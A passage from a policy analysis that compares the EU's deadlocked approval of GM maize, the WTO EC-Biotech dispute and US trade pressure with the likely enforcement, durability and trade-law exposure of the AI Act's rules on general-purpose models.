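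The opponents also had some scientific grounds. *The EU Adventures of 'Herculex'* (Weimer and Pisani, 2014) describes how EFSA became more cautious under pressure from national authorities and independent researchers. In 2011 EFSA estimated that the maize's pollen contained about 350 times as much insecticidal protein as the pollen of MON810, the GM maize the EU had approved in 1998. It recognised a possible risk to sensitive butterflies and moths, but still thought the maize unlikely to raise safety concerns if growers took precautions. Pioneer refused to change its monitoring plan, and the Commission's 2013 draft did not mention the risks in EFSA's newer opinions.

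During the ministers' debate, the health commissioner, Tonio Borg, said the Commission had no option but to approve the maize. Two days later twelve ministers asked him to withdraw the proposal, and the Greens in the Parliament threatened a motion of censure, according to European Sources Online's *EU set to grow more GM maize despite strong opposition*. The Commission did not approve the maize and asked EFSA to look at newly published studies. In January 2017 it returned to the committee with maize 1507, another GM maize called Bt11, and the renewal of MON810's licence.

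| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize 1507, ministers, February 2014 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Maize 1507, committee, January 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| MON810 renewal, committee, January 2017 | 10 | 12 | 6 |

None of these votes produced a qualified majority. In March 2017 most governments in the appeal committee voted against the two new crops, but they also fell short of a qualified majority, so the decision went back to the Commission (DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* (2017)). CAP Reform had expected the rules to oblige the Commission to approve maize 1507 at that point. But in November 2024, 23 years after Pioneer applied for that approval, MON810 was still the only GM crop that European farmers could legally grow for sale.

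The EU licensed MON810 maize in 1998 for ten years, and an application for renewal followed in 2007. The authorities have never decided on it, and EU law keeps the old licence valid until they do, as Meunier (2024) explains in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*. MON810 is therefore still grown, while the same failure to decide has kept maize 1507 out of the fields.

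### The 2015 opt-out

The Commission tried to escape the deadlock by letting governments decide for their own territory. Its July 2010 proposal gained new support during the dispute over maize 1507 and became Directive 2015/412. A government may now restrict or ban the growing of an EU-approved GM crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without contradicting EFSA's risk assessment. Previously, governments that banned approved crops had to claim new evidence of danger. A government can also ask the company to leave its territory out of the application, and the exclusion takes effect unless the company objects within 30 days.

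Nineteen member states have used the directive to keep the three types of maize out of all or part of their territory. The Commission hoped that these governments would then stop opposing crops that others wanted to grow, and to some extent they did. Between 2014 and 2017, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania switched from opposing maize 1507 to supporting it, while Croatia, Malta and Slovakia moved to abstaining. Sweden switched from support to opposition. Supporters were still far from a qualified majority. By Greenpeace's figures, the ten governments that voted to renew MON810's licence represented 47% of the EU's population, and they needed 65%.

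The directive therefore settled much of the dispute over national bans but did not end the deadlock over approvals. A government that had already opted out could do little for its own farmers by voting in favour, and the vote could still cause political trouble at home. Seed companies also had less reason to press for approval, since it would now allow cultivation in only a minority of countries.

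### What indecision does under the AI Act

Much like MON810, a general-purpose AI model is already on sale and stays on sale unless the Commission acts. No committee of member states votes on individual models, and providers do not have to wait for a favourable scientific opinion. Governments that consider a model dangerous have no equivalent of the 1999 declaration, because they have no approval to withhold.

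Requests for information have opposite effects under the two laws. When national authorities asked a seed company for more data, the crop stayed off the market until the answers arrived, and often for years afterwards. When the AI Office asks a model provider for documents, as it first did in August 2026, the provider can keep selling the model while it prepares its reply. A slow inquiry cost Pioneer money, but it could benefit an AI company.

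The history of maize 1507 also gives reason to doubt that the Commission will act quickly on unpopular decisions. It delayed for years despite a deadline in EU law and a court ruling against it. Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president in 2014, complained that the rules forced the Commission to authorise GMOs that most member states opposed, and promised to review those rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission takes every enforcement decision on general-purpose models itself. Because member states do not vote on these decisions, the Commission alone would have to answer for a large fine on an American company and any retaliation that followed.

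Outsiders would also find it harder to force a decision. Pioneer could sue because EU law allows a company to complain that an institution failed to address a decision to it. A safety group that wanted the Commission to fine an AI provider would be asking for a decision addressed to someone else, so a court would probably dismiss its case. Member states and the Parliament can also sue the Commission for failing to act, but under the AI Act the Commission only "may" impose fines, whereas the judges in Pioneer's case could rely on a fixed duty and a 120-day period.

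Indecision does not always help AI companies, however. The safety duties apply without a Commission decision, so a provider that ignores them is breaking the law even if nobody opens a case. The computing threshold also applies automatically. Unless the Commission raises the threshold above 10^25 operations, more models will cross it every year as computing gets cheaper, and the frontier AI rules will cover more companies.

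If the Commission raised the threshold by delegated act, the change would take effect unless a qualified majority in the Council or a majority of all members of the Parliament objected. A minority of governments was enough to sustain the 1999 moratorium, but a minority in the Council could not stop this change. In 2014 even 19 of the 28 governments were too few to reach a qualified majority against maize 1507.

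The Parliament is a more likely obstacle. In October 2025 it objected by 433 votes to 166 to authorising another GM maize for import (European Parliament, 2025). That objection did not bind the Commission, but 433 votes against a delegated act would defeat it, because 361 of the 720 members are enough. It is uncertain whether as many members would object over a computing threshold, because they have opposed GM crops for years and few voters follow the details of AI law.

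### Is the AI Act hard to kill?

The voting rules that make it easy to do nothing also make it hard to repeal a law. Openly deleting Article 55 would require the full lawmaking procedure, in which any four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population could block it.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay from autumn 2025, gives further reasons to expect the Act to survive, although its author thinks the law harmful and wants it cut back. The EU has a budget of only about 1% of its national income and no direct power to tax. The author argues that its officials and politicians therefore make their mark by passing laws. A senior Commission official wins promotion with a new regulation, members of the Parliament are happy to work on it, and ministers like to look active. Repeal offers none of them a similar reward, and it would require the people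 who negotiated the law in detail to admit a mistake. Member states are also too divided to demand fundamental change.

Some evidence fits this account, such as the long survival of the main GMO laws and the AI Act's first amendment, which left the duties on general-purpose models alone. But voting rules could explain this record without any assumption about what officials want. The attempt to loosen the rules for gene-edited plants is an example. The Commission proposed the change in July 2023, and the Parliament voted for a version of it in February 2024. GMWatch's *New GMOs* (2025) reports that a blocking minority of governments was still holding it up a year later, partly because of a dispute over patents. Inf'OGM's *Patents on GMOs/NGTs raise issues that the EU may refuse to address* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal in December 2025 and the Council adopted its position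 in April 2026. The law followed in June. The officials whom the essay describes as unable to undo their own work had proposed the loosening themselves. Governments resisted it, which delayed the change by about two years but did not prevent it.

Later events also count against the essay's claim that the EU cannot correct itself. Within a year the EU had postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, the part of the Act that the essay argued most strongly for stopping. Officials can evidently earn credit for simplifying laws as well as for adding duties. Gabriele Mazzini, whom the essay quotes, is a counterexample to the idea that authors defend their laws. He was the Act's main drafter inside the Commission, but he now wants to stop it or change it substantially, and doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all.

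Timing probably helped the postponement, because if governments had done nothing, rules they considered unready would have taken effect. The duties in Article 55 already apply, and no approaching date forces anyone to reconsider them. A government that dislikes them can also hope for lenient enforcement, which is much easier to obtain than a new law. Open repeal is therefore less likely, but mainly because opponents have easier ways to weaken the rules. The essay mentions one of them, the Commission's power to move AI systems and models out of the high-risk and systemic-risk categories, and treats it as an opportunity Brussels is too timid to take.

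The same protection makes the safety duties hard to strengthen. If the Commission opened few cases, the Parliament could not on its own add a deadline for investigations or give outsiders a right to demand an investigation. It can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission can decline, and any proposal would still need a qualified majority of governments. Supporters of stricter AI rules would then face the same hurdle that supporters of growing maize 1507 in Europe failed to clear.

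## The WTO case and the limits of trade litigation

While seed companies waited for a decision in Brussels, their governments took the EU to the World Trade Organization. WTO agreements bind the EU, and a member that loses a case and does not comply can face WTO-authorised tariffs. The complainants won in 2006, but the GMO laws stayed in place, and twenty years later the United States still complains about them at the WTO.

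### What the three governments claimed

On 13 May 2003 the United States asked the EU for consultations, the compulsory first step in a WTO dispute, and Canada and Argentina did the same. The talks failed, and in August the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body set up a single panel for the three cases, DS291 (United States), DS292 (Canada) and DS293 (Argentina).

The governments challenged the general halt in approvals, the delays to particular products and some member states' bans on products the EU had already approved. They relied mainly on the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. It lets governments set strict health protections, but these must have a scientific basis, and approval procedures must finish "without undue delay".

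The complainants did not challenge the EU's approval laws or its new labelling and tracing rules, probably because it is easier to show that a government is not applying its own law than that the law is unscientific. The United States was also concerned about other countries. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007) reports that the United States told the panel the European halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict biotech products.

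The EU denied that any general halt existed. It also argued that a practice without any formal or informal instrument behind it could not be a "measure" that a WTO panel could rule against. It defended the national bans as provisional measures, which the SPS Agreement allows when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

Most of the trade at stake was American corn, sold mainly to Spain and Portugal. The halt had almost wiped out these exports, which had been worth about $300 million a year. The loss was heavy for corn growers but very small relative to transatlantic trade.

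### What the panel decided

The panel took three years and wrote a 1,087-page report, plus annexes of about the same length. In February 2006 it gave the parties a confidential interim report, which two campaign groups put on their websites. The final report came out in September, and WTO members adopted it on 21 November 2006.

| Issue | Panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Did the EU halt approvals in general? | Yes, from June 1999 to August 2003, and this caused undue delay |
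| Did it delay individual products unduly? | Yes, 24 of the 27 in the case |
| Did bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg break the rules? | Yes, because no adequate risk assessment supported them |
| Did the EU's approval procedures lack an appropriate risk assessment? | Claim dismissed |
| Did the EU unjustifiably discriminate between WTO members? | Claim dismissed |
| Is GM food safe? | Not decided |
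| Do the EU's approval laws comply with WTO rules? | Not decided, because nobody had raised it |

The panel defined undue delay as an "unjustifiable loss of time". The reason for a delay mattered more than its length, and an authority could take as long as it reasonably needed to check that a product met its requirements. One GM potato had been under review for more than seven years, and the panel still thought the complainants had not shown that the delay was undue.

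The panel rejected two possible excuses for the general halt. The first was that the EU's laws had been inadequate until the labelling and tracing rules arrived. The panel answered that the EU could have attached such requirements as conditions to each approval. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that authorities could be cautious within reasonable limits, but said that unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline" and that incomplete science did not prevent an authority from deciding on an application.

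This reasoning obliged the EU to answer applicants, but not to approve their products. A refusal backed by a risk assessment would have raised different legal questions, which the panel did not have to consider. Sungjoon Cho, a trade lawyer, points out in the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* that the panel avoided a harder question in the same way. It held that the moratorium was not itself a health measure under the SPS Agreement and only affected how the approval procedure worked, so it did not have to decide whether the moratorium had a scientific basis.

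The six governments with national bans lost because EU scientific committees had already assessed the banned products. The SPS Agreement allows provisional bans only where there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, and the committees' assessments showed that there was enough. The governments had no risk assessment of their own to justify a ban.

The panel also declined to say whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law, calling the issue complex and unsettled. The EU had cited the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on trade in living GMOs that endorses precaution. The panel said it did not have to take the treaty into account because none of the complainants was a party to it. Cho wondered whether a case that had produced 2,000 pages on "narrow procedural issues" had been worth bringing.

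### Sanctions requested and suspended

The panel's order to the EU was mild. The EU had argued that the case was pointless because approvals had resumed in 2004. The panel ruled anyway, but told the EU to bring the general moratorium into line with WTO rules only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The EU did not have to change its approval laws, and the panel did not suggest how it should comply. On 19 December 2006 the EU announced that it would not appeal.

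The parties gave the EU until 21 November 2007 to comply, and later extended the deadline to 11 January 2008. Six days after it passed, the United States asked for permission to impose sanctions, though the two sides had already agreed that a panel would first examine whether the EU had complied. The EU objected to the proposed level of sanctions, which sent the matter to arbitration on 8 February. Ten days later the arbitrator suspended work at both sides' request, according to the European Commission's (2009) announcement of the settlement with Canada. The United States had already imposed tariffs over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, but in the GMO case it has never asked for the compliance review that would let the arbitration resume.

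The likely gains from sanctions were small. WTO sanctions may not exceed the value of the trade that the complainant loses because of the violation. Based on the corn trade, that limit was roughly a few hundred million dollars a year. The EU could have argued for a much lower limit, since it was approving products again. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, a corn-growing state, wanted a harder line, but according to the Congressional Research Service he recognised that retaliation might not succeed.

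Canada settled on 15 July 2009 and Argentina on 18 March 2010. Both agreed to meet the Commission twice a year to discuss pending applications, new EU legislation, accidental traces of unapproved GMOs in shipments, and crops that exporting countries approve before the EU does. Both had won their case, but neither obtained a change in EU law in exchange for ending it. The Commission said in its announcement that the EU "is not expected to modify its current regulatory regime on biotech products".

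The United States did not settle, so the EU still has to report its progress at the regular meetings of the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB). These reports have become a formality. The January 2024 report, the European Union's *European Communities* (2024), is a single sentence in which the EU mentions the two settlements and says it remains ready to continue discussions with the United States. By 24 July 2026 the EU had reached the 210th addendum to its original report. In its statement that day, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU listed a GM soybean that the Commission had approved on 2 June and several decisions the Commission had adopted on 29 June, after member states had again failed to reach a majority.

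### What the ruling changed

EU officials said in 2006 that the ruling would have no practical impact because approvals had already resumed. The dates support their claim, since the EU ended its moratorium by approving Bt-11 sweet corn two months after the WTO appointed the panel's members and more than two years before the ruling.

The complaint may have helped to end the moratorium, even though the ruling could not have. Governments had kept adding conditions for resuming approvals, and the pending WTO case gave the Commission a reason to stop waiting. Without the case, the EU would probably still have resumed approvals within a year or two, since the labelling and tracing rules were in force, but the Commission might have accepted another condition first.

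American officials argued that the system was still blocked. According to a WTO summary (2008), the EU told the Dispute Settlement Body in February 2008 that it had approved 17 applications since August 2003, seven of them in 2007. The United States answered that more than 40 were still waiting, including one from over ten years earlier, that some national bans were still in force, and that other governments had adopted the same bans. By July 2009 the EU's count had risen only to 21.

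The dispute has continued in much the same way since. In December 2025 the United States counted five approvals so far that year. In April 2026 it noted that the Commission had authorised only two products so far that year and asked for final approval of all products that had passed EFSA's risk assessment (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

The EU usually replies that applicants cause most of the delay. According to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) meeting, 25 January 2022* (2022), applicants used 85% of the time between the acceptance of an application and EFSA's opinion. This does not answer the American complaint, which is mainly about products that already have a favourable opinion and are waiting for a political decision. For that stage, the EU pointed to required steps such as a month of public consultation, but the waits are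 much longer than that and come largely from repeated votes without a majority.

The ruling did not revive the corn trade either. From 2007 the EU blocked American exports of corn gluten, an animal feed ingredient, because shipments could contain traces of GMOs it had not yet approved. The complainants had challenged the EU's slow approvals but not this zero-tolerance rule, and American farmers kept planting new varieties before the EU had approved them.

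The ruling's main achievement was probably to make another undeclared halt legally risky. The Commission now issues import approvals despite deadlock among the governments, and it can cite WTO obligations when they object, but EU law already required it to issue those approvals. The ruling did not change the approval laws or get maize 1507 into European fields.

### Would the AI rules break WTO law?

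The arguments that won the GMO case would be of little use against the frontier AI rules. A general-purpose model needs no approval, so its provider cannot complain of undue delay. Member states cannot easily copy the national GMO bans, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on these models. The SPS Agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health, so its requirement for a scientific risk assessment would not apply. A complainant would have to use the WTO's agreement on services (GATS) or its agreement on technical barriers to trade (TBT), which covers goods.

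It is unclear which WTO agreement covers an AI model. Sekine (2024) concludes in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that AI can be a good or a service. A robot with AI inside it is a good. A chatbot that provides information over the internet looks like a service. Products such as music, which sellers can deliver on a physical medium or electronically, are harder to classify, and WTO members have not settled how to treat them. A model that customers download and run on their own computers is similar.

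The EU has argued at the WTO that services rules should apply to digital products even if a seller could also deliver them as goods, but its AI Act borrows from product-safety law and treats AI systems largely as products. Most providers of the largest models sell access over the internet, so a panel would probably start with the services agreement.

#### The services agreement

GATS binds a government most tightly in the sectors it has promised to open. The EU promised access for computer services in the 1990s, and a complainant would argue that online access to a model is a computer service. In such a sector, a government may not limit the number of suppliers unless it has reserved the right to. When Antigua challenged the American ban on online gambling, the WTO's judges treated a complete ban on a service as a quota of zero.

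Article 55 of the AI Act sets safety duties rather than a quota, so any company that meets them can sell its model in Europe. A Commission order to take a model off the market would be easier to challenge, so a WTO case is more likely to follow an enforcement decision than to target the law alone.

Another GATS article requires that technical standards for services be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. Sekine thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems could count as such standards, and the same argument could extend to Article 55. The frontier AI rules fit this test poorly because they mostly protect third parties and do little to improve the service for customers. If a panel read the test literally, the EU might have to rely on the agreement's exceptions.

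A complainant could also allege discrimination, since most of the largest models are American. On paper the rules apply to every provider regardless of nationality, though a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, which costs a large company very little. The complaint would be stronger if the Commission fined only American providers and not a European company with a similar model. Even-handed enforcement would therefore also protect the EU at the WTO.

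#### The exceptions

If the rules broke a GATS obligation, the EU could still defend them as necessary to protect public order, public morals or human life and health, or to enforce other laws on safety or privacy. WTO judges usually let governments decide how much they value such aims. They are stricter about whether a measure is "necessary". They weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. Then they ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

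Sekine considers this the biggest hurdle for the AI Act, because the Act can keep non-compliant products off the market entirely. But the frontier AI rules require no permission before a launch, so they restrict trade much less than the GMO laws do. That makes them easier to defend before a panel, but also a weaker safeguard.

The EU would find it harder to show that the rules reduce risk. It would need to persuade the panel that model evaluations and incident reports help prevent disasters that have mostly not happened. The United States could propose voluntary commitments as a less restrictive alternative. The EU could answer that they do not provide the same protection, because a company can drop them when a competitor does.

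The security exception would be less useful. It covers measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", and a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that political or economic differences between governments are not enough to qualify. The AI Act also excludes military and national security systems from its scope, so it would be awkward to defend the Act as a security measure.

Sekine concludes that the AI Act can be considered consistent with WTO rules. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) identifies possible conflicts in the Act's bans, for example on social scoring and on systems that manipulate vulnerable people. These bans restrict trade far more than the safety duties on general-purpose models do. The legal risk to the frontier AI rules therefore seems modest, although no WTO panel has yet ruled on an AI law.

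#### Technical barriers and international standards

The TBT Agreement could apply if a panel treated a model as a good, or if a model came built into a device. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) sets out the agreement's main tests. A technical regulation must not discriminate unjustifiably or create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Governments should also base it on international standards where these exist, and a regulation based on them is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle.

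This presumption could help the EU or hurt it. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI that had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more. They cover terminology, risk management, bias, testing and governance, and include a certifiable standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The EU commissioned the Code of Practice for its own law. The Code is not an international standard, and it is much more specific than the ISO and IEC standards about the dangers of the most capable models.

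If ISO and IEC adopted a demanding standard for those models, the EU could align the Code with it and benefit from the presumption. If they adopted a weak one, a complainant could ask why the EU required more. The agreement lets a government depart from an international standard that would not achieve the government's aims, but the EU would have to defend the difference. American companies that dislike the Code and supporters of strict rules therefore both have a reason to help write the international standards.

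The TBT Agreement also lets governments object without years of litigation. Members must notify other members of draft technical rules that may affect trade, and several have already notified AI rules. Any member can raise a "specific trade concern" in the agreement's committee. This does not lead to a ruling, but it puts the objection on record.

### Appealing to a body with no members

In 2006 the EU could have appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. It chose not to, and the panel's report became binding. Today the Appellate Body has no judges, so an appeal would keep the report from becoming binding.

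The United States has blocked all new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. On 24 November 2026 a group of 132 governments proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials say the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments never agreed to, and have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

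A government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing. WTO members adopt a panel report almost automatically within 60 days unless a party appeals, in which case adoption has to wait until the appeal is over. Because there are no judges to hear the appeal, it never ends, so the report never becomes binding and the winner cannot get permission for sanctions.

Both Washington and Brussels have done this. In November 2025 the EU appealed a ruling against its duties on Indonesian steel. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling China had won against American clean-energy tax credits, at the same meeting where it blocked Appellate Body appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

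The EU might be embarrassed to block an American victory over the AI Act this way, since it presents itself as a defender of WTO rules and is the main driver of an interim arrangement whose members agree to send appeals to arbitration instead. But the United States has not joined the arrangement. In the steel case, the EU repeatedly asked Indonesia to join before relying on the empty Appellate Body, and it could make the same offer to Washington. If Washington refused, the EU could reasonably blame the United States for the lack of a working appeal.

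Unlike the United States, Canada and China take part in the interim arrangement. Canada brought the GMO case alongside the United States, and China has several large AI developers. If either won a case against the frontier AI rules, the EU could appeal to arbitrators, whose decision would bind it. Neither has as much to gain from such a case as the United States, whose companies supply most of the models in scope.

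The WTO can still authorise sanctions when the loser does not appeal. The United States accepted a ruling against its duties on Spanish olives, but the EU was not satisfied with how it complied. WTO members have since allowed the EU to retaliate, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. An American case over AI could reach the same stage only if the EU chose not to block it with an appeal.

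Litigation would also be slow. In the GMO case, the ruling was adopted 42 months after the first request for consultations, and the deadline to comply came 56 months after that request. On the same timetable, a case filed in January 2027 would produce a ruling in July 2030 and a deadline in September 2031. By then the disputed model would be long out of date, and the Commission might have changed the computing threshold or the Code for other reasons. AI companies that want relief from the rules before 2030 have little reason to ask Washington to bring a WTO case.

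The paralysis also means that the EU could not get a binding ruling against any American tariffs imposed in retaliation for the AI Act. Brazil is now testing how far the WTO can help in such a case. In November 2026 it asked for a panel on the additional duties of 25% and 12.5% that Washington had imposed under Section 301, the US law on unfair foreign practices. The United States objected, which can delay a panel only until a second request. Even if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal and keep the duties in place.

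## Tariff threats and trade negotiations

Besides bringing a case at the WTO, American officials pressed European governments directly over GM crops, before the ruling and for years after it, and achieved little. Since 2025 they have pressed the EU in a similar way over its digital laws, but with far larger tariff threats and with cars, energy and defence also under negotiation.

### Pressure over GM crops outside the WTO

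In January 2003 the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, called European policy on GM crops "Luddite" and blamed it for some African governments' refusal of American food aid. The New York Times reported in February that the White House had put off a WTO complaint about the policy because it wanted European support over Iraq. President George W. Bush repeated Zoellick's charge in May.

When the French government moved to ban MON810 maize in late 2007, the US ambassador in Paris, Craig Stapleton, advised Washington to draw up a retaliation list that would cause "some pain across the EU", in a cable that WikiLeaks published three years later. France adopted the ban anyway in early 2008, and Washington did not retaliate. France's highest administrative court did annul the ban, in 2011 and again in 2013, but the government brought it back each time.

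Diplomacy worked better with governments that already shared the US position. In 2009, after requests from a Spanish official and Monsanto, the US embassy in Madrid asked Washington for high-level support for Spain's position on GM crops. Spain continued to support GM cultivation but could not secure a majority among EU governments.

The EU and the United States negotiated the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) from 2013 to 2016, and American farm groups wanted it to speed up biotech approvals. The Commission said from the start that its basic GMO laws were not open to negotiation, but fear that it would give way on food standards helped turn the public against the talks. In October 2015 police counted 150,000 people at a protest against the agreement in Berlin, far more than any demonstration against GM crops had drawn in the 1990s. The talks stopped after Donald Trump's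 election in 2016, for several reasons besides food. ITIF is a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on Europe. Its *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) lists TTIP and a later transatlantic technology council among negotiations that failed after many meetings.

In July 2018, while Trump was threatening tariffs on European cars, he and Commission President Juncker agreed to work towards more trade in several products, including soybeans. By the Commission's count, EU imports of American soybeans more than doubled in the second half of that year. Most American soybeans are genetically modified, but these entered under existing approvals, so the increase was not a concession on GMOs. European buyers were already turning to American soybeans because a new Chinese tariff had made them cheap.

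The Office of the US Trade Representative still complains about slow and unpredictable EU biotech approvals in its annual reports on foreign trade barriers. In August 2025, the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trade that promised simpler health certificates for American pork and dairy products but did not mention GMOs. Over two decades, Washington had obtained import approvals, regular meetings and some soybean sales, but no change in the approval laws, no end to national bans and no permission for European farmers to grow new GM crops.

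### What the EU promised at Turnberry

The joint statement put into writing a deal that Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made in Turnberry, Scotland, on 27 July 2025. Trump had threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods from 1 August. Under the deal, the United States capped its tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, and the EU agreed to remove its duties on American industrial goods. The EU also said that its companies would buy $750 billion of American energy through 2028. Politico's *All the trade promises* (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026) calls that pledge unrealistic from the start.

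Accounts differ on whether the EU also gave way on technology. Gijs and colleagues list easing tech regulations among the promises the two leaders made to each other. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote a few weeks after the deal that Brussels had made no such concession and had insisted that the AI Act and its other digital rules were not up for negotiation (*Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*, The Salt Lake Tribune). That December, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the deal contained language against discrimination towards American digital companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

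The joint statement is closer to Bradford's account. Both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the only specific promises were that the EU would not charge for network use and that neither side would impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement did not mention the AI Act. The EU considers its digital laws justified, so it could sign without promising to change them, but Washington could later accuse it of breaking its word.

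The EU took almost eleven months to pass the tariff cuts, and Trump threatened much higher duties if it did not finish by 4 July 2026, as the South China Morning Post's *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026) reported. On 16 June the Parliament approved the main law by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions, and the legislation was complete by mid-July. Members of the Parliament added protections. The cuts expire on 31 December 2029 unless lawmakers renew them, and a safeguard mechanism protects European industry and farming, according to the European Parliament's *EU-US trade* (2026).

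On the day of that vote, the Parliament also backed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of a campaign to cut regulation across many fields, which is a simpler explanation for it than a trade concession to the United States. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), reports that American state lawmakers on a GMF-organised visit to Brussels the following month found many EU officials in favour of that campaign. American pressure may have made the postponement more attractive, but Europeans worried about competitiveness already had sufficient reason to want it.

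### Which EU rules Washington has threatened

American officials often attack "digital rules" as a group, although the laws are very different. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how a few very large technology companies may use their market power. Several member states also tax the revenue of digital companies. The tariff threats since 2025 have mostly concerned these measures.

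| Date | What Washington did | What it objected to |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris | AI regulation in general, the DSA and EU privacy law |
| April 2025 | The US mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission | The draft Code of Practice under the AI Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and rules on digital services and markets |
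| September 2025 | Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation | A $3.5 billion antitrust fine on Google |
| December 2025 | USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies | EU digital rules, days after a DSA fine on the social network X |
| June 2026 | Trump threatened a 100% tariff | New digital taxes in EU countries |
| July 2026 | Trump announced a Section 301 investigation | An €890 million DMA fine on Google |

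Only the first two concerned AI rules, and neither came with a specific penalty. In Paris, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector" could kill a promising industry. Bradford describes this as an attack on the AI Act, but the EU laws Vance singled out were the DSA and the privacy law. In the same week, the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. It said lawmakers had no prospect of agreeing on the proposal, which had been stuck for more than two years. The Commission was still defending the withdrawal in October 2026, when members of the Parliament called for reviving the directive.

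In its more direct letter of April 2025, the US mission argued against adopting the Code of Practice as drafted. It also sent its objections to several European governments. The Commission still published the Code in July, less than three weeks before the Turnberry meeting, when the EU wanted to avoid a 30% tariff. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign it.

Fines seem to provoke Washington more than laws do. The threats of September and December 2025 and of July 2026 all came within days of a fine on an American company. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), issued on the day of the latest Google fine, Greer objected to that fine, to two other DMA decisions on Google and to a state-backed loan for Airbus. He did not mention the AI Act, whose enforcement powers were due to begin ten days later. The Commission has not yet fined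 anyone under those powers, so Washington's silence is weak evidence of how it would react to such a fine.

Trade talks can also affect enforcement. Reuters reported at the start of September 2025 that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up the fine on Google while the EU waited for Washington to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the fine within the week. In July 2026 it fined Google again, although new American tariffs were imminent. Trade pressure delayed one decision by days and prevented neither. But the antitrust officials had years of evidence and well-tested powers. An AI Office with no earlier cases would find it harder to insist on a first fine if the trade commissioner asked it to wait.

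### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices that burden American commerce. USTR can start an investigation on its own initiative, but it must ask the foreign government for consultations, take written comments and hold a hearing. It then decides whether the practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory", normally within 12 months. A practice can be unreasonable even if it breaks no trade agreement, and USTR can impose tariffs without an outside ruling.

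If USTR finds against the practice, it can impose tariffs, quotas or other restrictions, even on goods unrelated to the dispute. Washington could answer rules for digital platforms with tariffs on physical products, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). It could also retaliate against services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that USTR, in its December 2025 warning, named European companies that it said enjoyed free access to the American market, including the software company SAP and Mistral AI, the French developer of general-purpose models.

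These powers reach far into domestic policy. In 2026 USTR opened an investigation into what it considers Germany's underpayment for innovative medicines. A safety requirement for AI models would be a less unusual target than a national health system's drug prices.

Section 301 does not always change other countries' policies, however. In 2019 USTR investigated France's tax on digital services and found it discriminatory. It prepared tariffs on French goods, then suspended them in favour of international tax talks, which ITIF (2026) complains have yet to produce results. France kept collecting the tax. Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so it had much more to lose than France, which also had the support of the rest of the EU.

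### What the Supreme Court changed

Trump based most of his 2025 tariffs on an emergency-powers law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law did not authorise them. He replaced them with a temporary 10% import tax, which expired on 24 July, and the US Trade Representative (USTR) started Section 301 investigations as a basis for more lasting tariffs. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reports that USTR intended the investigations to cover many of the issues behind the original tariffs.

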